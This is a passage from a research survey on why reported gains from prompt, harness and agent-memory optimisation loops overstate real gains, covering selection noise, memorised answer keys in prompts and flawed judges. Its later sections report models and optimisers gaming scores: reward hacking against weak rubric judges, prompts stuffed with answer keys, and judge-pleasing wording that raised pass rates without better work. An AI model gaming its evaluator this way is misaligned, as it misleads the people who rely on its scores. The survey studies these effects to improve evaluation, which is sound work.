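The small set made GEPA worse at choosing between programs but gave it ten times as many to choose from, and the two effects roughly cancelled. Hu and Tang found signs of the poorer choices when they scored up to a dozen programs from each 1,000-run search on held-out data. With 16 selection examples on TREC, the best of these programs beat the one GEPA returned by 4.9 points on average. With 256 examples, the difference was 0.2. The 4.9-point figure is rough. The best of a dozen held-out scores is partly due to luck, but the dozen programs were only about a quarter of the pool, so they may have missed a better one.

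MIPROv2 provides a cleaner test because it writes its candidate instructions before the search begins. Hu and Tang gave it nearly identical instructions and the same number of trials with both sizes of selection set, so the smaller set did not allow more search. On TREC, the returned program's real gain was 5.8 points with 16 examples and 11.4 with 256, and the larger set did better with all five seeds. The larger set also cost sixteen times as much to use. The gains MIPROv2 reported were almost equal, at 11.2 and 12.1 points, so a developer could not have told from them that one program had improved about twice as much as the other.

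On Banking77, the reported gain from MIPROv2 with 16 examples was 5 points, but the resulting programs were 1.6 points worse than the starting one. Ties were also common with so few examples. In three of the ten runs with 16 examples, six to nine candidates tied for the top score, and MIPROv2 kept the first, which was the unchanged starting program. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking claims against evidence tied at 16 out of 24 on the development set but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out examples.

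A reported gain can therefore be too high even when the prompt is no worse, as happened with GEPA on 16 examples. A developer with a fixed budget could reasonably use the small set for the search, provided they do not use the resulting score to decide whether the work was worthwhile.

An unbiased estimate of the gain can take relatively few evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current prompts on 64 examples that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 20-round loop with 16 selection examples uses on its candidates. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average real gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so 64 examples are too few to confirm a small gain, though they can reveal a large false one.

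### Changed answers behind a small net gain

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) recorded which individual answers changed when an optimiser rewrote a prompt. GPT-5 wrote the revisions, and two cheaper models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, performed the tasks. The tasks covered law, general knowledge, following instructions, competition mathematics and removing private details from requests.

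Across 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the selection data and 5.2 on the test data, so about two thirds of the average gain survived. Selection accuracy improved in twelve of the runs. Test accuracy also improved in nine of those twelve, and the other three each got one fewer test example right.

Two thirds is a high share for selection sets of only 14 to 32 examples. This may be partly because each run had at most three rounds with one new prompt per round, which left few chances to select a prompt that scored well by luck. Some runs also returned the last prompt whatever its score, so they did not select for a high score. However, the optimiser saw the selection examples as feedback, which could inflate their scores in other ways. Each run used a single seed and a test set of 30 to 66 examples, so the two-thirds figure is only a rough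 estimate. Gains also shrank on new data in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), where a reward gain measured on 24 selection tasks fell to 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks.

Many more answers switched between right and wrong than the net change in accuracy shows. On a task about whether statements count as hearsay under US law, the revised prompt for GPT-4o-mini corrected eight of the 49 test answers and spoiled nine, so 17 answers changed for a net loss of one. On the general-knowledge questions, the same model's revised prompts changed 54 answers for a net improvement of eight. In five of the nine combinations of task and model, the number of changed answers was at least five times the net change.

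On the hearsay task, 17 of 49 answers changed, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.35 / 49), or about 8 points. The measured loss of 2 points is therefore compatible with a substantial gain or a substantial loss. If answers changed at the same rate on the 25 selection examples, the standard error there would be about 12 points, as large as the gain the optimiser reported on them.

Some results change between runs because the model is inconsistent. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on 42 instruction-following examples, one result changed. A revised prompt changed ten results on the same examples, so the revision probably caused most of those changes. However, the two measurements used different starting prompts, and a single repeat gives a weak estimate of the inconsistency.

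In a further experiment on the hearsay task, Mitra and Mahmud told the optimiser which answers its last edit had corrected or spoiled. This reduced the average number of answers that changed per round from 5.2 to 3.1 on the 25 examples used for feedback, but the prompts' test accuracy still fell by more than 5 points, both with and without the extra information.

### How optimistic is the best score after a search?

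A developer can also finish the search, keep a shortlist of prompts, and score them all on a fresh set of examples. The best score is still biased upwards, but the fresh examples have not shaped the prompts. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this case with eleven open models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They produced the shortlists with random search and DSPy, at four search budgets.

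The best score on the fresh set exceeded a reference that separates choosing prompts from measuring their accuracy by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method. The reference method repeatedly splits the fresh set in half, uses one half to assign each prompt a weight, and uses the other half to measure the weighted average accuracy.

A difference of that size can reverse a decision. On mathematics, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with the default prompt. The best score for an optimised prompt was 21.4%, which suggests a gain, but the reference for the optimised prompts was 19.3%, slightly below the default. With shortlists from random search, the best score and the reference led to the same conclusion about whether optimisation had helped in only 21 of 44 cases on mathematics and 15 of 44 on law. With DSPy, they did so in 33 of 44 on mathematics and 40 of 44 on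 law.

However, most of this difference comes from how the reference is weighted, not from luck. A prompt that is 10 points more accurate gets only about 1.1 times the weight, so the reference is close to the accuracy of an average prompt on the shortlist, whereas a developer would normally deploy the best one. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the accuracy it was meant to predict on new data, the best score was off by only 0.22 points on average, and their own method by 0.24. Both led to the right conclusion about optimisation in 165 of 176 cases.

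This result fits the winner's curse, which predicts much less bias from choosing once on fresh examples than from choosing over many rounds on a small reused set. It also means the 1-to-3-point difference should not be read as how much optimisers' reported gains are inflated.

### Evolved harnesses and plain repetition

Hu and Tang, Mitra and Mahmud, and Zhang and colleagues all used small or inexpensive models. Hu and Tang's largest model had 27 billion parameters and only wrote prompts, and Zhang and colleagues ran all their models on a single consumer graphics card, so the size of the real gains may not carry over to stronger systems. The overstatement can persist with a better model, though. When Hu and Tang had a 14-billion-parameter model write prompts for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, the real gain on TREC with 16 examples nearly doubled to 26 points, but the final prompts' selection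 scores were still 22 points too high.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used much more capable models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini). They optimised the agent's whole harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. Their benchmark was Terminal-Bench 2.1, which has 89 tasks that an agent solves from the command line.

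An optimisation loop gives the agent many attempts at the same tasks, and some attempts succeed by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore compared harness optimisation with simpler methods, allowing each method five attempts per task. Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the original harness. Sequential refinement also keeps the harness fixed, but lets the agent learn from its previous attempt. Between attempts, harness evolution revises one harness shared by all tasks, while harness scaling revises a separate harness for each task. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over the three models.

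| Method | Final answer, no tests available | Solved in at least one of five attempts, tests available |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 85.6 |

When the agent had no tests and had to judge its own attempts, the evolved harness did slightly worse than the original. With tests, five attempts with evolving harnesses solved 79% of tasks, compared with 82% for five attempts with the original harness. Gaps of 3 points could be due to chance with 89 tasks and two runs per method, but the results provide no evidence that evolving the harness helped more than retrying with the original.

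In this comparison, as in most earlier work on harness evolution, the tests that guided the search also determined the final score. To measure transfer, Wang and colleagues divided the benchmark into 45 tasks for evolving the harness, 10 for selecting a version and 34 held-out tasks. The average held-out score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 did not change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With twice as many rounds, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points instead. Thirty-four tasks are too few to reliably detect an improvement of a few points, and 10 are very few for choosing between versions, but a large general improvement would probably have shown up.

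*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) compared two ways of choosing a final harness in 16 settings, using either its score on the tasks from the search or its score on separate validation tasks. Choosing by the validation score improved held-out results in some settings but did not reliably prevent overfitting.

Wang and colleagues found a clear benefit in long games, where the agent receives detailed feedback and must work out unfamiliar rules. They tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that scores how efficiently an agent plays compared with people. When Claude Opus 4.8 could revise its harness (its memory, skills and tools) during play, its average score was 77.5, compared with 43.3 with a fixed harness and the same limit on moves. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. Much of the improvement came from small programs that the agents wrote, such as one that compares successive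 images of the game. Each agent was scored on the same game it had adapted its harness to, so the gain is real for anyone who wants that game solved, but it does not measure how the revised harness would perform on another game.

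## Is the loop fitting noise, memorising examples or exploiting a flawed score?

A reported gain can exceed the real one because the selection score is noisy, the optimiser has copied answers from its examples into the prompt, or the score rewards something other than quality. A developer needs to know which problem a loop has, because a larger selection set helps against noise but does not fix a score that rewards the wrong thing.

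Noise in the selection score shrinks as the selection set grows, so if adding examples closes the gap between that score and the score on new examples, the gap was mostly due to noise. An artifact that has memorised answers does much better on the examples the optimiser read than on new examples of the same kind. Memorised answers can raise the selection score only if the selection set includes some of the examples the optimiser read, as it does when GEPA uses one set for both feedback and selection.

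A flawed score is harder to detect, because the held-out score has the same flaw. A judge that gives long answers higher scores will do so on 500 new examples as well as on the original 24. The held-out gain can then match the selection gain even though the answers are no better. The flaw appears only when someone scores the same answers with a better judge, with different criteria or by hand.

### A prompt full of answers that earned nothing

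In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues used GEPA to improve an agent that answers questions by writing reports with citations from a fixed collection of news articles. One model plans the work and delegates the searching to another, and GEPA rewrote the prompts of both. A report with the wrong answer scores zero. Otherwise it scores between 0 and 1, depending on whether its links work, its sources are relevant, those sources support the specific claims, and its citations are numbered correctly. Language models judge relevance and support.

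The experiment used 24 tasks for feedback, 24 for selection and 500 for held-out testing. No topic appeared in more than one set, so an answer copied from a feedback task could not help on a held-out task. GEPA's best prompts raised the selection score by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874, but the held-out score by only 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781 (95% confidence interval for the gain: 0.051 to 0.107). Two further runs with different random seeds gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the held-out tasks, and their selection scores overstated those gains by 0.160 and 0.034.

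Nearly half of the winning text (52% of the planner's prompt and 39% of the researcher's) was an answer key that listed feedback questions word for word, with their answers and source addresses. Across the seven versions that GEPA scored, the key's share of the text had a correlation of 0.83 with the selection score. This is consistent with memorisation causing the inflated gain, but the same edits also added useful rules about citations, so the correlation cannot separate the two effects.

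Lumer and colleagues therefore scored the original and winning prompts on the exact feedback questions, and on new questions about the same topics.

| Questions | Number | Gain over the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Selection tasks | 24 | 0.202 |
| Held-out tasks on new topics | 500 | 0.079 |
| Exact feedback questions | 24 | 0.090 |
| New questions, feedback topics covered by the answer key | 48 | 0.071 |
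| New questions, other feedback topics | 48 | 0.154 |

If the answer key had produced the selection gain, the gain on the exact feedback questions should have been close to 0.202. It was 0.090, about the same as on new topics. With only 24 questions, this result alone could not rule out a sizeable effect from the answer key. The agent also answered 92% of these questions correctly with either prompt, which is stronger evidence. It could already find most of the answers, so a list of them could add little. The same list might help on a task where the agent often fails to find the answer.

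The split also made memorisation unlikely from the start, because the selection tasks shared no topics with the feedback tasks. Lumer and colleagues infer by elimination that the cause was noise, but they did not test this directly by running a larger selection set. Noise could plausibly produce a gap of this size, though. Their held-out results imply that the change on a single task has a standard deviation of about 0.32, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.065. The overstatement of 0.123 is just under twice that, and picking the best of six rewrites pushes it upwards.

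Lumer and colleagues also argue that a stable memorisation effect would not vary fivefold between runs, as the overstatement did. This is weaker evidence, because each run produced a different prompt, and the amount of memorisation may have differed too.

### Which edits and which feedback produced the real gain?

The useful part of the winning prompt is a few rules for the agent: put the answer first, attach one claim to each citation, check that the page supports the claim, cite only pages in the collection and number citations in order. To test these rules alone, Lumer and colleagues deleted the prompt's answer key and two examples that contained answers. On 100 held-out tasks, the shortened prompt gained 0.047, or 57% of the full prompt's gain of 0.083.

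The recipe described as hand-written is an edited copy of the optimiser's prompt, so it does not show that a person would have thought of the same rules. Its gain is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.011 to 0.106. The shortened prompt scored 0.036 lower than the full one. That difference could be chance, or the deleted text may have been useful because its examples showed the agent what a good citation looks like.

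In a separate experiment, Lumer and colleagues varied the scoring that GEPA worked from. In the standard version, the reflection model received a written comment on each part of the score. One variant used a coarser three-level scale, another averaged three rounds of judging, and the last replaced the comments with a single number. They ran each version with two seeds and scored all the resulting prompts the same way on 120 held-out tasks.

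| Scoring used in the loop | Selection gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on each part, fine scale | 0.118 | 0.075 |
| Comments on each part, three-level scale | 0.150 | 0.079 |
| Comments on each part, judged three times | 0.109 | 0.059 |
| Single number | 0.040 | −0.021 |

Only single-number feedback failed to produce a held-out gain. The reflection model can learn from a bare score that a report was poor, but not whether the links were dead or the sources failed to support the claims. The evidence is thin, though. One of the two single-number runs accepted no changes, so the negative average comes from one prompt, and all of these results come from one agent and one task.

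In the version with repeated judging, averaging three judgements should have removed much of the judge's inconsistency, yet the overstatement was about 0.05, compared with 0.04 for a single judgement. If that holds with more seeds, it would suggest that most of the noise came from the small number of tasks or from the agent's own variation between runs.

### Prompts that grow longer and narrower

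Optimisers sometimes write rules that apply to only one example. An answer key is an extreme case, but milder rules of this kind also fill prompts with special cases. In the deep-research experiment, GEPA's last two candidates were its longest, and one of them expanded the planner's prompt from the original 679 words to 3,261. Both scored lower than the version they came from, but the drops of 0.069 and 0.034 could be noise on 24 tasks.

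Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, studied this kind of growth directly. Their concern is a prompt that does well on the kind of data used to optimise it and fails when the data change. In a task about counting objects, an instruction to list each item before counting applies to every input, while a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables applies to very few. They define a rule's scope as its average relevance, from 0 to 1, across inputs that pose the same task with different wording, size or difficulty. A prompt's inefficiency is then

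inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope).

A 200-token prompt with an average scope of 0.8 has an inefficiency of 40, while a 400-token prompt with an average scope of 0.5 has an inefficiency of 200. Extra length adds little inefficiency if the rules are general.

Ideally, an optimiser would minimise the task error plus a penalty proportional to this quantity, which statisticians call regularisation. Nobody can measure scope directly, so TextReg approximates the penalty with instructions to a language model. The model first classifies each proposed correction as a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. It also uses a list of earlier corrections, because one that keeps recurring is more likely to be general. After each rewrite, TextReg checks whether the prompt grew by more than 20%, and the model judges whether the rules became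 narrower. If either happened, TextReg adds an instruction to the next rewrite to shorten or generalise the prompt while still making the correction the task needs.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on logic and object-shuffling puzzles with three objects, then tested them on versions with five and seven objects. They compared TextReg with TextGrad, an optimiser that rewrites prompts using a model's written criticism and lacks TextReg's penalty. Over 12 rounds, TextGrad's prompts grew from 41 to 351 tokens, and accuracy on the seven-object puzzles fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompts reached 160 tokens, with 47.0% accuracy. Length alone does not explain the difference, since the optimiser REVOLVE produced shorter prompts than TextReg, at 131 tokens, but reached only 43.9% accuracy.

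An ordinary held-out set would not have revealed the problem. On new three-object puzzles, TextGrad's prompts averaged 91.0% and TextReg's 88.8%, so a developer who tested only on those would have preferred TextGrad. A held-out set can reveal this kind of overfitting only if it includes the harder or different cases that the prompt will be used on later.

Some of TextReg's advantage comes from extra computation. It averaged 60.2% across the four harder puzzle sets and four test models, compared with 53.3% for TextGrad, but it made about twice as many calls to the model that writes the prompts. With a similar number of calls, TextGrad reached 57.9%, reducing TextReg's lead from about 7 points to 2.3. The main comparison also tested the prompts on both different puzzles and different models from those used during optimisation. When Fu and colleagues used the same model throughout, TextReg led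 on the seven-object shuffling puzzles by 3.2 points with Llama-3-8B and 1.7 with Phi-3.5-Mini. The penalty therefore seems to help small models by a few points.

### When the true score falls as the measured score rises

A judge that marks every answer 10 points too high does no harm in a loop, because the error cancels out when two versions are compared. Errors do damage when the judge overrates some kinds of answer more than others, because an optimiser can then raise the score by producing more of those answers.

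*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured over-optimisation with reward models, which learn from human choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true one. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's choices, then optimised a language model's answers to score well on the smaller models.

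They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, repeated updates to the language model's weights raise the small reward model's score. With both methods, the small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed

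true score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's usual ones (it is the square root of a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The constant α sets the initial rise and β the later decline. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and beyond d = α/β the answers are worse than they were before any optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it also held in a later test with up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true score declined more slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the word over-optimisation for the stage at which a higher measured reward means a lower true one.

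Independent, normally distributed noise would not produce this decline. On average, a fixed share of each rise in the measured score would be real, as in the winner's-curse formula, so the true score would rise more slowly than the measured score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn to favour longer answers and keep rewarding length after it stops improving them.

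A falling held-out score is not enough to show that a prompt loop has a flawed judge, because the loop can accept harmful rewrites through noise alone. This differs from best-of-n sampling, where every answer comes from the same starting model, so even a random choice does not lower the score on average.

### Where rubric rewards stand in 2026

Recent work has found the same rise and fall with rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for each question. A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted share met becomes the reward for reinforcement learning. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers to a separate medical benchmark with GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around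 step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%.

The divergence between the two curves suggests that the answers increasingly exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors. If one judge were only more lenient by a fixed amount, the curves would stay the same distance apart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge might instead make different errors as the answers change.

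A score may be flawed because of the judge or the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two by training one model with a weak judge and another with a strong one, then checking both with a panel of three leading models. They measured how often all three panel models rejected a criterion that the training judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

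The strong judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. The panel chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when it used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to rewarding answers for including something, and under 9% to checking that claims were true or that unwanted content was absent. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each version only once, and their reference judges are also language models, but the reversal is large.

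Changing the criteria can expose such a gap even when the judge stays the same. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded a 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of medical criteria. Training raised the model's score on the detailed criteria for each case from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria, which physicians wrote to check whether an answer gets the main decision right, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The training reward was a weighted sum, so an answer that missed the critical decision could make up the points with easy additions. When a group of criteria counted only if the answer met all of them, with the wording unchanged, the model recovered about a third of the loss.

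Consulting other judges does not always settle whether training improved a model. In the same experiments, two judges without a rubric both preferred the untrained model on medical questions and the trained one on writing tasks. On science questions, however, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the trained model's answers almost every time, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's about 90% of the time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this uncertainty by planting known biases in a judge, which makes it possible to identify when a model starts to exploit them.

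The remedies so far are partial. Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut is rewarded every time. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions. It slowed the decline but did not stop it, and on science questions the 8-billion-parameter model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing the rubric before training begins.

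### Changing the judge in a prompt loop

The rubric experiments updated a model's weights hundreds of times, whereas a prompt loop may accept only a handful of changes. A few changes can still be enough to exploit the score if the optimiser finds words that the judge rates highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a loop that raised the judged pass rate for an agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adding such words, while the agent became no better at finding defects.

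Rescoring answers with different judges can also support a result. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) took ten prompts from each of two optimisers and rescored their saved answers with judges from other model families. The optimiser that led under the original Llama judge also led under every other judge, although a flaw that helped both optimisers equally would not have changed the ranking.

The choice of new judge matters too, because some are stricter than others. On legal questions, *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found that prompts optimised with a lenient judge's feedback transferred better to strict judges than the reverse. A lower gain under a new judge may therefore be partly due to a difference in strictness.

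Lumer and colleagues tested their winning prompt on 12 held-out tasks, where it gained 0.129 with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge of citations and 0.069 with the original OpenAI judges. Twelve tasks are too few to measure the size of the gain, but there was no sign that it depended on the original judges' preferences. One of the researchers labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' verdicts. The original judge of factual support matched these labels 80% of the time, and in seven of its nine errors it accepted a source that was on topic but did not support the claim. A longer search could exploit this leniency by finding prompts that produce more citations of this kind.

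## Do loops that optimise against an external score settle down on their own?

The best score in an optimisation loop nearly always levels off, but performance on held-out examples may still be rising, falling or swinging at that point. People call a loop stable when its artifact stops changing, its best score stops rising, or its held-out performance stops moving, but only held-out performance indicates how well the artifact will work for users.

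A loop that keeps a change only if it raises the score on a fixed set of examples must eventually stop changing its artifact. With 24 pass-or-fail examples, there are only 25 possible scores, so a loop that stores the current version's score can accept at most 24 changes, however long it runs. The stored score also never falls, because the loop rejects any version that scores lower. Both facts hold even if none of the accepted changes helps on new examples.

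### A plateau made entirely of luck

Suppose that all candidates are equally good, and that each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 9 points, roughly the standard error for 24 examples at 70% accuracy. The more candidates the loop tries, the further its best score rises above the true accuracy:

| Candidates tried | Expected best score minus true accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
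| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 16 | 16 |
| 64 | 21 |
| 256 | 25 |

A developer watching this loop would see the score rise quickly and then level off, although nothing had actually improved. In a real loop, candidates share some of their errors, so the score would rise less, but the curve would have the same shape.

Improvements also become rarer at a predictable rate. If the candidates are equally good and their scores differ only through noise, the tenth has a one-in-ten chance of setting a new record and the fiftieth a one-in-fifty chance. Over 50 candidates, the loop would find about 3.5 improvements after its first score, on average, and the last 20 candidates would have a 60% chance of producing none. The same pattern appears when the scores are perfectly accurate and the candidates are random variations of differing quality, so a flattening curve cannot show whether the earlier gains were real.

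### Do gains shrink on held-out examples?

*ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language-model agents that proposes experiments, runs them and keeps notes on the results. In one task, the system looked for the best way to train a small language model in 20 minutes. It measured each attempt in bits per byte, which is lower when the model predicts text better. Each campaign was set to stop after 50 experiments, or earlier if 20 in a row brought no improvement.

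Every campaign continued until its budget ran out. If the stopping rule worked as described, each must have produced a new best result at least once in its last 20 experiments, so none had clearly settled. The reported score is not an independent check, because the agents that propose experiments also see it.

Five runs of the full system with the same model and identical inputs also ended with different best scores, ranging from 0.964 to 1.020. If each had reached the best possible score, the results should have been closer together. This spread makes single runs hard to interpret. Hogan and colleagues report that a run without the shared notes scored 0.994, 2.5% worse than the full system's main run. But the five runs of the full system also averaged 0.994.

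*SkillForge* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it measured every round on held-out cases. The paper's agent drafts replies to customers of Alibaba's cloud service by following a skill, a package of instructions and reference documents. After each round, language models looked for patterns in the replies that disagreed with human experts' replies and edited the skill to correct them. The researchers sorted 1,883 support tickets by date, used a new quarter of them for each of three rounds, and kept the latest quarter for evaluation. A judge model measured how often the agent's replies were consistent with the experts'. The table shows how many percentage points each round added.

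| Starting skill | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 4.09 | 5.55 | 1.35 | 10.99 |
| Generated from company documents and tickets | 2.36 | 4.95 | 1.92 | 9.23 |
| Generated without them | 7.70 | 0.70 | 3.20 | 11.60 |

The total gains are large. Liu and colleagues conclude that the loop was approaching a ceiling, but the gains do not shrink steadily in any row. The held-out quarter contained roughly 930 replies. If a fifth of the results changed between versions, the standard error for one round's gain would be about 1.5 points, so some of the smaller gains could be chance. Three rounds are also very few for identifying a plateau.

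Errors in tool use, tone and clarifying questions continued to fall, while errors caused by missing or incorrect knowledge stopped falling after the first round. This suggests that the loop was running out of problems it could fix by editing instructions. Unlike a flat score alone, that is a reason to expect further gains to be small.

### Overcorrection with six positive cases

Other loops become less reliable as they continue. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a program that rewrites prompts for finding symptoms in doctors' notes. Pythia started with only the name of a symptom, such as "brain fog", and rewrote the prompt over seven rounds using 200 development notes. The researchers also scored every round on 200 held-out notes.

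Pythia tracks two measures, each with its own target. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the prompt finds, and specificity is the share of negative notes that it leaves unflagged. If sensitivity is too low, one agent explains each missed case and another adds signs to look for. If specificity is too low, the agents explain the false alarms and add exclusions. A rewrite that corrects one problem can cause the other, and the next rewrite then shifts the prompt back in the other direction.

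Only 3% of the notes mentioned brain fog, and held-out sensitivity for it swung between 1.0 and 0.0. In rounds 3 and 6 the prompt found no cases, yet its accuracy was still 95% to 97% because nearly all the notes did not mention brain fog.

The number of cases behind these swings can be worked out from another result. Cagan and colleagues also tested a list of expert-chosen terms, which flagged all 200 held-out notes and had an F1 score of 0.058. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms:

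F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + missed cases).

With six true cases, flagging everything gives 12/206, or 0.058. Five cases would give 0.049 and seven would give 0.068, so the held-out set must have contained six. The development set had the same number of notes, so it probably contained about six too. With six cases, each one changes sensitivity by 17 points, so a rewrite that suits two or three particular notes can look like a major improvement.

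The researchers used the same six notes in every round, and the prompts went from finding all six to finding none, so the swings are not just sampling noise. However, six notes are too few to show how much sensitivity would have changed across a hospital's records.

Performance also declined for more common symptoms. For chest pain, which was present in 12% of notes, F1 fell from 0.72 in the first round to 0.60 in the last. For shortness of breath, present in 23%, it fell from 0.75 to 0.41. Cagan and colleagues argue that the instability is worse for rarer symptoms. The swings in sensitivity fit this, but the F1 scores fit it less well, since shortness of breath was the most common symptom and its score fell more than that of chest pain. With one run per symptom, the order of the symptoms could be due to chance.

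The researchers then tried two remedies. A guiding agent monitored the results and, when a round brought no improvement, told the system to try a different approach. A selector agent instead let all seven rounds finish and chose the prompt with the best F1 on the development notes. The table gives held-out F1.

| Symptom | Final round, no remedy | Best result with guiding agent | Best round chosen afterwards |
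|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On brain fog, the guiding agent produced the highest development F1, 0.47, but a held-out F1 of zero. Cagan and colleagues suggest that intervening gave the system more ways to fit the development notes. We would expect this result from the winner's curse when a more active search relies on about six positive cases.

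Choosing a prompt after the loop had finished prevented the collapse, but the selector chose the first round for all three symptoms and discarded the six later rounds. For brain fog, the second round's prompt would have reached 0.44 on the held-out notes, but selecting on development scores missed it. The experiment therefore supports keeping earlier versions, but it does not show that selection makes a long loop worthwhile.

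### Good instructions buried under later additions

A loop's results can also worsen gradually as it adds instructions. *SELFOP* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) optimised a skill for an agent that reproduces known software vulnerabilities. The agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini, had to write an input that triggered a specified bug, and a program checked whether it did. At each of 14 steps, the agent attempted 16 new training tasks, and a language model edited the skill based on the results.

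In an early version, the optimiser received separate suggestions from every task. It adopted changes supported by as few as one of 12 failed tasks. When two suggestions contradicted each other, such as advice to broaden the search and advice to commit to one path, it adopted both 78% of the time. The researchers then grouped similar suggestions and kept those that came from at least 20% of the tasks in a batch. This version's success rate on 40 validation tasks reached 50% by step 6, but later fell to the low 40s.

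That fall is only about three tasks out of 40, and the standard error is about 8 points. The saved versions of the skill are stronger evidence that the decline was real. The optimiser had created overlapping reference files and kept repeating advice already in the skill, which diluted the instructions that had produced the early gains.

SelfOp's remedy is to label each suggestion before the optimiser acts on it. A "hard" suggestion fills a gap, so the optimiser may add new material. A "soft" one concerns advice the skill already gives but the agent doesn't follow, so the optimiser may only clarify that passage or make it more prominent. With these labels, validation success kept rising until step 11, when it reached 62.5%. The final skill was also the longest, at 4,219 words. Growth alone was therefore not the problem, which fits TextReg's finding that general rules can justify a longer prompt.

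The labels' benefit is much smaller on the 80 test tasks. The best validation score rose by 12.5 points, but the test score of the version with the best validation score rose only from 48% to 51%, and repeated tests of a single version varied by 2 to 3 points. The labels may well have prevented the late decline, but these results don't show that the labels made the chosen skill much better.

### Mistakes that feed later mistakes

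Some agents write lessons into a memory after each task and consult it on later ones. These agents keep changing their own instructions, usually without checking whether each addition helps. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, tested two such methods on web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory saves reusable procedures from successful attempts, while ReasoningBank draws broader lessons from both successes and failures. Both received the true result of each task.

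The researchers ran every experiment three times. With memory, the standard deviation across runs was higher than without it in 17 of 24 comparisons, lower in five and the same in two. On tasks involving the software platform GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give a poor estimate of spread, and both methods were compared with the same baseline runs, so the count of 17 is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, memory could plausibly increase the spread, because an accident early in a run changes the memory, which then affects the rest of the run.

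For example, in one set of map tasks, the agent sometimes estimated a distance with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a sphere, when the map website failed to load. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the method. The earlier in a run it saved the method, the more often it retrieved it later, including for questions about travel time, where a straight-line distance is a poor substitute for a route.

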